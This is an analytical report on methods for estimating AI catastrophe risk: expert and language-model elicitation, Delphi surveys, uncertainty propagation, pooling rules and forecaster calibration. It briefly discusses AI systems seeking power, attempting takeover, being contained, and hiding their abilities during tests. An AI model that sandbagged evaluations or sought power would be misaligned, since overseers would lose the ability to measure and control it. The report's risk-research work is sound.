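SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the companion study, and nine took part. They worked on one scenario, in which moderately skilled criminals lock a small firm's data and threaten to publish it. Each expert was asked for about 50 estimates, covering five tasks for each of ten parameters, with a range and reasons for every estimate. To reduce the work, the team skipped parameters whose baseline was already 85% or more, since AI could hardly raise them. The experts gave their estimates in two rounds and, between them, discussed their answers in an online workshop run by superforecasters.

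The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. For quantities, the spread also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Probabilities varied less partly because they can't exceed 100%. Someone who thinks AI will transform hacking can at most double a probability of 50%, but could multiply the number of attackers by 20. The narrower spread on probabilities is therefore weak evidence that the experts understood those parameters better.

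Some answers suggest lapses of attention. One expert gave a value three times lower than the stated baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave identical estimates for all five tasks on one parameter. That expert may think AI doesn't affect the parameter, or may just have been tired. A modeller can catch both cases with a simple automatic check and ask the expert for an explanation before using the number.

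The study also compared the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between their best guesses and the group's average. A person who disagrees with eight informed colleagues has some reason to be less certain, so an expert's ranges should be wider where their best guess is further from the average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. Some experts evidently took little account of their disagreement with the group when they set their ranges. The correlations don't show who was right, because the whole group could be far from the truth.

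### Language models in place of experts

One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people with rare skills. SaferAI therefore also asked language models to estimate the parameters. The companion study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds, such as a specialist in simulated attacks. The model first analysed the benchmark task, then gave an estimate with a range and reasons. Kauk, by contrast, asked language models for the overall risk of existential catastrophe.

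SaferAI tested this approach in several ways. In earlier trials, language models could tell from a task's description roughly how long the fastest human team had needed to solve it. The models' estimates changed sensibly when the researchers made the attacker more skilled or the defences stronger, and they closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. Describing the same AI system by its score on one benchmark or the other changed the estimates by no more than 3.6 percentage points.

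These tests show that the estimates are fairly consistent, but they don't show whether the estimates are accurate. In the ransomware scenario, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compound because the quantities are multiplied together, so if the probabilities are equal but each of three quantities is half as large, the total is one-eighth as large. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language models'.

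The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. This may only mean that one model given five job descriptions gives less varied answers than nine people do. The models sometimes estimated a smaller increase in risk for a harder task than for an easier one, although by definition a system that can solve the harder task can also solve the easier one.

The ranges caused another problem. The study calculates the mean of a quantity as

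mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline for the damage per attack has a most likely value of $1 million, a minimum of $0.1 million and a maximum of $20 million, which gives a mean of about $4 million. If a language model keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the mean falls to $1 million and the risk appears to drop by three-quarters. The study reports that this effect helped make 2025's AI systems appear to *reduce* the harm from espionage and from ransomware attacks on large firms. The language models' answers also included the argument that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers.

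*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used human experts to estimate the effect of AI in only one of its nine scenarios. For the others, it used estimates from language models, which a cybersecurity expert checked for implausible values. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

### A Delphi study with 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method for a much broader question. In September 2025, its experts began rating 24 kinds of AI risk, though each rated only the kinds they said they knew about. To rate a risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In October and November, they saw charts of the group's answers, along with anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed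 all three rounds.

The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the four risks with the highest average severity, and for misalignment.

| Risk | If present practices continue | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
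| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The first figure has a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not where the true risk probably lies.

The categories overlap, so the figures can't simply be combined. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under either of the top two rows. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but if all of them came from the same event, the chance would be 10%. The study didn't ask for this combined probability and warns readers not to infer that it is high.

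The paper reports how much the experts agreed at the end, but not how much their ratings changed between rounds, so the final agreement doesn't show how much they learned from one another. The later questionnaires also came with each person's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave those answers unchanged.

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups are to each risk. The study counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and a majority (more than 60% according to the methods section, more than 50% according to the supplement) were exactly on it. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of 5 but only 14% of those with a median of 3. The rule explains some of this difference, because at least half of the answers must be 5 for the median to be 5, which is already close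 to the required majority, while the median can be 3 even if hardly anybody chose 3.

The experts' severity estimates differed most in the probability they gave to catastrophe. The researchers warn that the experts are specialists in AI risk with no tested forecasting record, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated the areas they work on, which may be the ones that worry them most. The researchers describe the results as a summary of what the experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

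### How wording changes the answer

In the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts gave different researchers different versions of its question about existential risk. Researchers asked about future AI advances causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, gave a median probability of 5%. The median was 10% among those asked about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The second probability shouldn't be higher, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The means were closer together, at 16.2% and 19.4%. Many people answer in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

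Definitions can matter even more. The Delphi study counted a million deaths as catastrophic, while the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament set the threshold at about 800 million. For 2030, forecasting tournaments gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the Delphi study's figures. The participants also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to definitions alone.

Before the Delphi study began, six people completed a trial version while thinking aloud. They pointed out that the threshold for catastrophic financial loss, $10 billion, was too low, since cybercrime already costs more than that each year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct level to choose.

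Experts also need to know what to compare the harm with. One participant in the Delphi study gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. An expert could count every resulting death, or only those that the best realistic alternative would have prevented. SaferAI settles this for cyber attacks by setting a baseline and asking how much harm AI adds to it. The Delphi study had no such baseline, so two experts who expected the same events could give different answers.

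### From break-ins to power-seeking

A modeller could use the same procedure to get experts' estimates for a break-in at a small firm and for Carlsmith's fourth premise, which is about AI systems that do great damage by seeking power, but would have much less information to give the experts about the premise.

| | A criminal breaks into a small firm | A deployed AI system seeks power |
|---|---|---|
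| What experts have seen | Thousands of similar attacks | Arguments, and tests of less capable systems |
| Definition | Access that the firm didn't authorise | Depends on which behaviour counts as seeking power |
| Baseline without AI | Crime statistics and incident reports | None, because the event requires AI |
| Later check | Next year's attacks | Possibly none until the damage is done |

SaferAI acknowledges that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense. The Delphi study likewise says that misalignment has no historical rate, whereas past cybercrime can partly anchor an estimate.

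Test results can leave large disagreements between experts unresolved. Suppose AI systems carry out a billion tasks a year, each with the same small, independent chance of a serious attempt to take power. If that chance is one in a trillion, the probability of at least one attempt in a year is 0.1%. If it is one in a billion, the probability is 63%. A developer who ran 10,000 tests would almost certainly see no attempt in either case, so two experts could accept the same test results and still give yearly probabilities that differ by a factor of 630. In practice, the tasks wouldn't be independent, because copies of one system share its faults. A system might also hide its abilities during tests, or testers might fail to bring them out. SaferAI expects this possibility to outweigh every other parameter in a model that includes it.

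Elicitation could still remove some of the confusion. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed widely about whether alignment is hard, and they had no second round to compare definitions. Discussion might have narrowed the range of their estimates by showing where their definitions differed. Much of the disagreement would probably have remained, as the gap between participants did after the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate.

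## Carrying uncertainty through the model and combining experts

Even after discussion, experts usually give different numbers for each parameter. A modeller can enter a range of values for each one and carry the ranges through to the result. The result then shows how uncertain the inputs were, which it wouldn't if she chose a single number near the middle for each parameter and multiplied them.

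### Replacing a number with a distribution

Suppose a catastrophe requires six stages, each with a probability of 0.6. Multiplying these point estimates (single numbers used as if they were exact) gives 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

Now suppose the modeller doubts the 0.6. She thinks each stage's probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, which still averages 0.6. She has replaced the point estimate with a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over probabilities.

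Such a distribution can describe how much experts differ or how much one person doubts her own estimate. The second use is puzzling because a subjective probability already expresses doubt. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests treating the spread as a sign of how far new information would move the estimate. Suppose two people both estimate a probability of 0.6. One expects to learn nothing more, while the other expects a report tomorrow to change her estimate to 0.3 or 0.9. They should accept the same bets today, but the second person has more reason to wait for the report.

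To carry the doubt through to the result, modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every stage at random, multiplies them, records the product and repeats this thousands of times. With only two values per stage there are just 64 equally likely combinations, so we can list them instead:

| Stages at 0.3 | Combinations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.1% |
| 1 | 6 | 17.7% |
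| 2 | 15 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.66% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.22% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.07% |

The mean of the 64 products is still 4.7%, but the median is only 2.0%. The median falls because low and high values don't cancel out when multiplied. Lowering one stage from 0.6 to 0.3 halves the product, while raising another from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies it by 1.5, so the two changes together leave three-quarters of the original figure. A few combinations with very high products keep the mean unchanged.

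Real models usually allow a continuous range of values, so they need simulation. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* fits a bell curve to the logarithms of the reviewers' odds for each of Carlsmith's premises, which keeps every simulated probability between 0 and 1. Simulation adds random error. In the six-stage example, the mean of 100 runs would typically be wrong by about 0.8 percentage points, and the mean of 10,000 runs by about 0.08. More runs reduce this error but can't correct a badly chosen 0.3 or 0.9.

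### When the stages move together

The mean stayed at 4.7% because the stages varied independently. For any two uncertain quantities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E means the average and cov is the covariance. The covariance is positive if x tends to be above its average when y is above its own, and it is zero if the two are independent. For two independent stages, the average product is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and repeating the step for the other four gives 4.7%.

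Suppose instead that all the stages are at 0.3 or all are at 0.9. The covariance of any two is then 0.09, so their average product is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. Each further stage adds another positive covariance:

| Number of stages | Mean if independent | Mean if they move together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 45% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 29.6% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 26.6% |

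The last figure is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶. The same doubts about the same six stages can therefore give an overall risk of about 5% or 27%. Even a weak link between the stages raises the mean, which is about 9% if there is a 20% chance that they all move together and an 80% chance that they are independent. Negative covariance would lower the mean. If the stages came in three pairs, with one of each pair at 0.3 whenever the other was at 0.9, the product would always be 2.0%.

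A forecaster can also reach 27% without a second-order distribution by updating after each stage, as in the earlier example of the candidate with hidden strength. The probabilities for the six stages are then 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, which multiply to 27%.

### Whether doubt makes the world safer

A 2022 essay, "Dissolving" AI Risk, used simulation to argue that most people who worry about AI overestimate the danger. Its author entered it in a competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that put the risk at about 15% and said that an estimate below 3% would greatly change its plans. The author asked 42 readers of websites popular with people concerned about AI to estimate probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's premises. The simulation picked one answer at random for each premise, usually from different people, and multiplied the answers together. It repeated this 5,000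 times.

Just over half of the results were below 3%, which the author took to mean that we probably live in a low-risk world. The essay's best estimate of the risk was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts back to a probability.

In the discussion of the essay, the author also reported the arithmetic mean and worked out the results with each respondent's answers kept together:

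| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers drawn separately for each stage | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. The choice of average changes the result by a factor of six or more. Mixing different people's answers nearly halves the arithmetic mean, because respondents who gave high answers at one stage tended to give high answers at others. The 1.6% estimate also depends heavily on extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each stage raised it to about 7%.

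*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* argues that the fall in risk is an illusion. The paper starts with Carlsmith's 5% estimate and gradually widens the distribution around each premise. The median risk fell to about 0.75%, but the mean fell only slightly, and only because the paper held each input's median constant rather than its mean.

For a decision based on expected value, the mean is the right figure. Suppose an insurer covers 64 ships, one for each combination in the first table, and each ship's chance of sinking is the product for that combination. If the insurer pays $1,000 for each loss, it can expect to pay about $2,990 in total. Charging every owner for the median risk would bring in only $1,260. The few ships with a 53% or 18% chance of sinking account for more than half of the expected cost.

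Medians also mislead when the model is reversed. Suppose humanity survives only if it solves six problems, each with a 0.6 chance of being solved. The risk is then 95.3%. If each chance is instead equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, the median risk rises to 98.0%, while the mean stays at 95.3%. Someone who relied on medians would conclude that uncertainty lowers the risk when catastrophe requires six steps and raises it when survival does.

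The reply is right about the average, but it doesn't show that 5% is the correct mean. The builders acknowledge that the covariances between Carlsmith's premises are probably not zero, though their model treats them as zero. If the covariances are positive, the mean should rise as the distributions widen.

The essay's claim about low-risk worlds has a separate weakness, which is that the simulated distribution shows how much people's answers vary, not how likely the world is to be safe. Two respondents could both give a stage a 50% chance for different reasons. One might think the outcome depends on choices nobody has made yet. The other might think the stage is already either almost certain or almost impossible, and not know which. Only the second has described a high-risk world and a low-risk one, but the survey records the same number for both.

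Even so, the essay's advice to study the stages with the widest spread is sensible. It found that differing answers about whether people could contain a hostile AI contributed most to the gap between low and high totals. Research that settled this question could move the overall estimate a long way in either direction.

### Why the Fermi paradox is different

The essay took its method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which applied it to a question where uncertainty does change the answer. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between estimates that the galaxy should contain many civilisations and the absence of any sign of them. The estimates usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets that develop life.

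Sandberg and colleagues give a toy model in which nine factors are multiplied to get the chance that a civilisation arises around a particular star. Each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its midpoint, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars contains 100 civilisations on average. The chance that it contains none is then less than one in 10⁴³. But when a simulation draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time, even though the average number of civilisations is still 100.

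The difference arises because we want the probability of an empty galaxy rather than the average number of civilisations. If the expected number of civilisations is N, the chance that there are none is about e⁻ᴺ, which is close to 1 when N is tiny and practically zero when N is large. Suppose N is equally likely to be 0 or 200. The average is 100, but there is a 50% chance that the galaxy is empty. Entering the average in the formula would make an empty galaxy seem almost impossible.

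The overall risk of catastrophe depends only on the mean of the probability distribution, whereas the chance of an empty galaxy depends on how much of the distribution lies near zero. If the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the overall risk is 10%, the same as if the probability were known to be 0.1.

Sandberg and colleagues also built a distribution from published estimates, drawing each factor's value from a different source. The expected number of civilisations had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but there was a 30% chance that it was below one. Someone who knew only the mean would be very surprised to see no sign of other civilisations. The equivalent question about AI would be how likely further research is to lower an estimate of the risk below 3%, and for that question the lower part of the distribution does matter.

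### Whether the reviewers' answers are correlated

Carlsmith's six premises form 15 pairs. In 13 of them, the log odds his reviewers gave the two premises are positively correlated, so a reviewer who gave one premise a high probability tended to give others a high probability too.

If each correlation were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, two or fewer would be negative only 0.4% of the time. That exaggerates the evidence, because the 15 correlations share the same six sets of answers. With only about a dozen reviewers, one person whose answers were all unusually high or low could also make many of the correlations positive. Soares is such a person, and his row is partly artificial. He answered only three questions, so the correlations use two of his 95% answers, split into equal parts, to fill the remaining five premises.

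The correlations also describe people's opinions, so they don't prove that the premises themselves are linked. Reviewers' answers may move together because some reviewers are optimistic about everything, or because some expect sudden jumps in AI's abilities, which would make both alignment and stopping a takeover harder. Reviewers may also differ in how willing they are to give extreme answers. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so they should already allow for one event making the next more likely.

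The correlations between a reviewer's estimates are a reason not to draw each stage from a different reviewer. When *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* simulated the reviewers' views with independent stages, about one simulated expert in ten put the risk above 15%. Among the twelve real reviewers, four put it above 10%. A pessimistic reviewer can easily give high estimates for all six stages, which independent draws rarely produce.

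Suppose Wanda gives every stage in the six-stage example a probability of 0.3 and Xavier gives every stage 0.9. Wanda's total is 0.07% and Xavier's is 53%. Someone who thinks one of them is right about everything, and that it is equally likely to be either, should average the totals and put the risk at 27%. Averaging their probabilities at each stage and then multiplying gives 4.7%, which makes sense only if being right about one stage is no evidence of being right about the next. The correlations among Carlsmith's reviewers suggest the truth lies between these cases, but they are too weak to show where.

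### Three ways to pool

Pooling uses a stated rule to combine several people's probabilities into one. Different rules can give widely different results when one expert says 0.1% and another says 20%. The table shows the results for this case, and how they change if the lower answer is a hundred times smaller or if a third expert says 1%.

| Experts' answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
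|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 20% | 10% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 0.001%, 20% | 10% | 0.16% | 10% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 1% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 0.29% | 1% |

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one expert is right but doesn't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this rule using an example of two experts who say 1% and 10%. The mean hardly changes when a low estimate becomes far lower, because the other expert might still be right. Critics see this as a fault, since an expert who says 0.001% may know something that an expert who says 0.1% does not.

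The geometric mean of odds suits someone who thinks that each expert has part of the evidence and that their judgements should be averaged on a logarithmic scale. It also gives the same result whether the experts' estimates are pooled before or after an update that multiplies both experts' odds by the same factor. If that factor is four, probabilities of 0.1% and 20% rise to 0.4% and 50%, and the geometric mean of the new odds gives 6.0%. Pooling first and then multiplying the pooled odds by four also gives 6.0%. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, updating first gives 25% and pooling first gives 31%. These two results agree only if the pooler also gives more weight to the expert who had considered the new evidence more likely.

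A single extreme answer can dominate the geometric mean of odds. If one engineer says a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing today and another says one in a billion, the pooled figure is about one in 32,000, but few people would cross the bridge after hearing the first engineer. An answer of exactly zero makes the pooled figure zero whatever anyone else says, and some participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave that answer for extinction caused by AI.

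Using the median means assuming that the middle of the group is the best guide and that the size of extreme answers contains little information. This protects against typing errors and wild guesses. But with two experts the median is the same as the arithmetic mean, and with three it is the middle expert's answer. Adding the expert who says 1% lowers the median from 10% to 1%.

Tests on questions with known outcomes slightly favour the geometric mean of odds. On 847 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the results more than changing the rule for combining them did. These tests are weak evidence about which rule to use for AI catastrophe, because the questions had many forecasters and ordinary outcomes. The geometric and arithmetic methods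 usually differ by less than three percentage points when individual answers lie between 10% and 90%, so a rule that works well in that range could still do badly when two experts answer 0.1% and 20%.

A modeller also has to decide whether to pool the experts' answers at each stage or only their totals. For Wanda and Xavier, this changes the result as much as the choice of rule:

| | Pool each stage, then multiply | Multiply, then pool the totals |
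|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.7% | 27% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.5% | 2.8% |

The arithmetic mean gives the lowest figure but one in this table and also the highest. Anyone who publishes a pooled estimate should therefore state the rule and the point at which they applied it. (Dempster's and Yager's rules, from evidence theory, combine weights of evidence instead of probabilities.)

### Keeping rival models apart

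None of these figures describes what Wanda or Xavier believes. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* says that any expected value based on pooling such different opinions would be hard to defend. One alternative is to present the rival models side by side, each with its own results. The article suggests doing this with Carlsmith's chain and a model in which survival requires several successes, but only the Carlsmith model had been finished.

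Separate results are most useful when a policy would lower the risk in one model and raise it in another. With the invented effects of confinement used earlier, isolating an AI lowered the risk from 0.51 to 0.27 under the values Baum and colleagues assigned to Bostrom, but raised it from 0.10 to 0.12 under those they assigned to Goertzel. The average fell from 0.31 to 0.19, so a reader who saw only the average would think confinement was clearly safer. With the separate figures, the reader can see that the choice depends on who is right, and researchers have a reason to look for a policy that works in both models.

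The objection to keeping models separate is that someone still has to decide what to do. An official who sees estimates of 0.1% and 20% may choose the one that supports what she already wanted to do. Whatever she decides, she will act as though she had given each model some weight, and stating those weights lets others challenge them.

She can avoid choosing an exact weight by calculating the weight at which the decision changes. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost only if the risk is at least 2%. If w is the weight on the expert who says 20%, and the other expert says 0.1%, the average risk reaches 2% when 20w + 0.1(1 − w) = 2, which makes w about 0.095. Anyone who thinks the more worried expert has at least a one-in-ten chance of being right should support the measure, and opponents would have to explain why the chance is lower.

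## Checking whether the forecasters are calibrated

An official deciding how much weight to give two experts would want to know which of them has forecast better in the past. That depends on both how well calibrated each expert is and how well each can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose it rains on 6 days out of 20. Yusuf gives a 30% chance of rain every day. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Zoe says 50% on ten of the days, and it rains on five of them. She says 10% on the other ten, and it rains on one. She is calibrated too, and her forecasts are much more useful. Adam picks out the same ten risky days as Zoe, but says 90% for those and 1% for the rest.

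A scoring rule is a formula that grades such forecasts once the outcomes are known. The Brier score squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score uses the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Both appear here as penalties, so lower is better. On a wet day, Zoe's 50% costs her (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 under the Brier score and −ln 0.5 = 0.69 under the log score. The averages over the 20 days are:

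| | Forecasts | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yusuf | 30% every day | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Zoe | 50% or 10% | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Adam | 90% or 1% | 0.25 | 0.84 |

Adam is as good as Zoe at spotting the risky days, but he exaggerates so much that he scores worse than Yusuf.

Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. If the true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected extra penalty is (q − p)² under the Brier score and

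p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

under the log score. Both are zero when q equals p. The rules differ most for extreme forecasts. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier penalties are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their log penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. Someone who said 0% gets an infinite log penalty.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, partly to collect forecasts that it could score over the following decades. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of them in AI. They worked in teams and wrote out their reasons, and the two groups later debated each other. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. It couldn't wait for the outcomes of questions about the years after 2030,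 so on those questions it rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 2100:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts disagreed with one another even more than the two medians suggest. A quarter of them put extinction at 0.25% or less and another quarter at 12% or more. Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain little of the gap between the groups. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk on the assumption that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' figure was still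 six times as high. (The follow-up survey didn't define extinction as precisely, so the comparison is rough.)

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the original hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to converge. They didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although participants could earn money by persuading others.

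Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. They report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. People who expect AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also forecast this way. But the strongest believers also expected other participants' long-range estimates of AI risk to be higher than they were, which is harder to explain that way.

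In comments on the announcement, some participants gave more mundane explanations, such as hastily written notes, waits of more than a week for a reply, and fatigue by the time the two groups met. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A better-organised debate might have changed more minds, but the eight-week collaboration that followed in 2023 also changed few.

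### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

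But individual participants didn't beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median was slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

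Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
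| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each column were one person's forecasts, the average log penalty would be about 2.6 for the superforecasters and 1.6 for the experts. The experts did clearly better by this measure, but all four questions concern the same burst of progress, so they are much weaker evidence than four unrelated questions would be.

On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate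 on climate. This may be part of the reason the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

Accuracy on these short-run questions had close to zero correlation with the various estimates of long-term risk, so the first results are almost no help in deciding whether 3% or 0.38% is the better number. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress do count somewhat against their low estimates, because someone surprised by how fast AI improves has a reason to reconsider what it might do. How much they count depends on how much of the superforecasters' optimism rested on slow progress, and the follow-up survey suggests that much of it didn't.

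The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' log penalty will be 4.6 and the experts' 2.4. If he doesn't, the penalties will be 0.01 and 0.09. In comparing the two groups, one "yes" would therefore count as much as about 26 similar questions answered "no". In 2025, the institute announced a panel of experts who would forecast AI progress repeatedly, which should give it more outcomes to score.

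### Whether anyone could detect an exaggerated risk

People find very small probabilities hard to state consistently. The tournament's full report describes a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a related problem. People mostly ignore very unlikely events, but they tend to overestimate the probability of such events when asked to think about them, as they are in a survey about extinction.

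In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if forecasters exaggerate small risks, in practice we will never be able to detect it from their scores. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probabilities of the events they forecast, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F and G would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before there was a 95% chance that F had the better record. They conclude that a systematic exaggeration of this kind is "simply empirically undetectable".

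Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G forecast *different* events. This makes the comparison much harder, because most of the difference between the two scores then comes from who happened to get the easier questions. Tournaments normally ask everyone the same questions. The following calculation, which is original to this report, gives the number for that case.

Call G's minimum ε, which is 0.01. F and G differ only when the true probability p is below ε. For such an event, G's expected extra log penalty is roughly

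p ln(p/ε) + (ε − p).

Averaged over p from 0 to ε, the two parts are −ε/4 and ε/2, so F gains an average of ε/4 on each of these events. A fraction ε of all events are this unlikely, so F's average gain per forecast is m = ε²/4, or 0.000025.

F's lead grows in proportion to the number of forecasts N, while the effect of luck grows with its square root. For a 95% chance of being ahead, F's expected lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations. If v is the variance of the difference between their scores on one forecast, then

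N × m = 1.645 × √(N × v), so N = 2.7 × v/m².

When F and G forecast different events, each log score has a variance of about 0.25, so v is 0.5 and N is about two billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of a hundred million is smaller because they dropped the constants and kept only 1/ε⁴. When F and G forecast the same events, their scores are identical on 99 events out of 100, and nearly all of the remaining variance comes from the few times an unlikely event happens. This gives v = ε²/4, the same as m, and N = 10.8/ε², or 108,000. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, both m and v are 100 times as large, and N falls to 10.8/ε, or 1,080.

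| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events (Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events, with the constants | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same events, all below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

Simple arithmetic shows that the last row is about right. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 1,080 events should expect about 11 of them to happen. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%, only about 5 will. If 1% were the right probability for every event, 5 or fewer would happen only about 4% of the time.

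The formula approximates luck with a bell curve, which makes its result slightly optimistic when so few events happen. A more exact calculation gives F a 93% chance of being ahead after 1,080 forecasts, and F needs about 1,400 for a 95% chance. Being ahead is also weak evidence in a short record. After a single forecast from the last row, F would lead 99.5% of the time, because the event probably wouldn't happen, and G would have expected that too. F's lead becomes too large to explain by a few years with unusually few events only after around a thousand forecasts.

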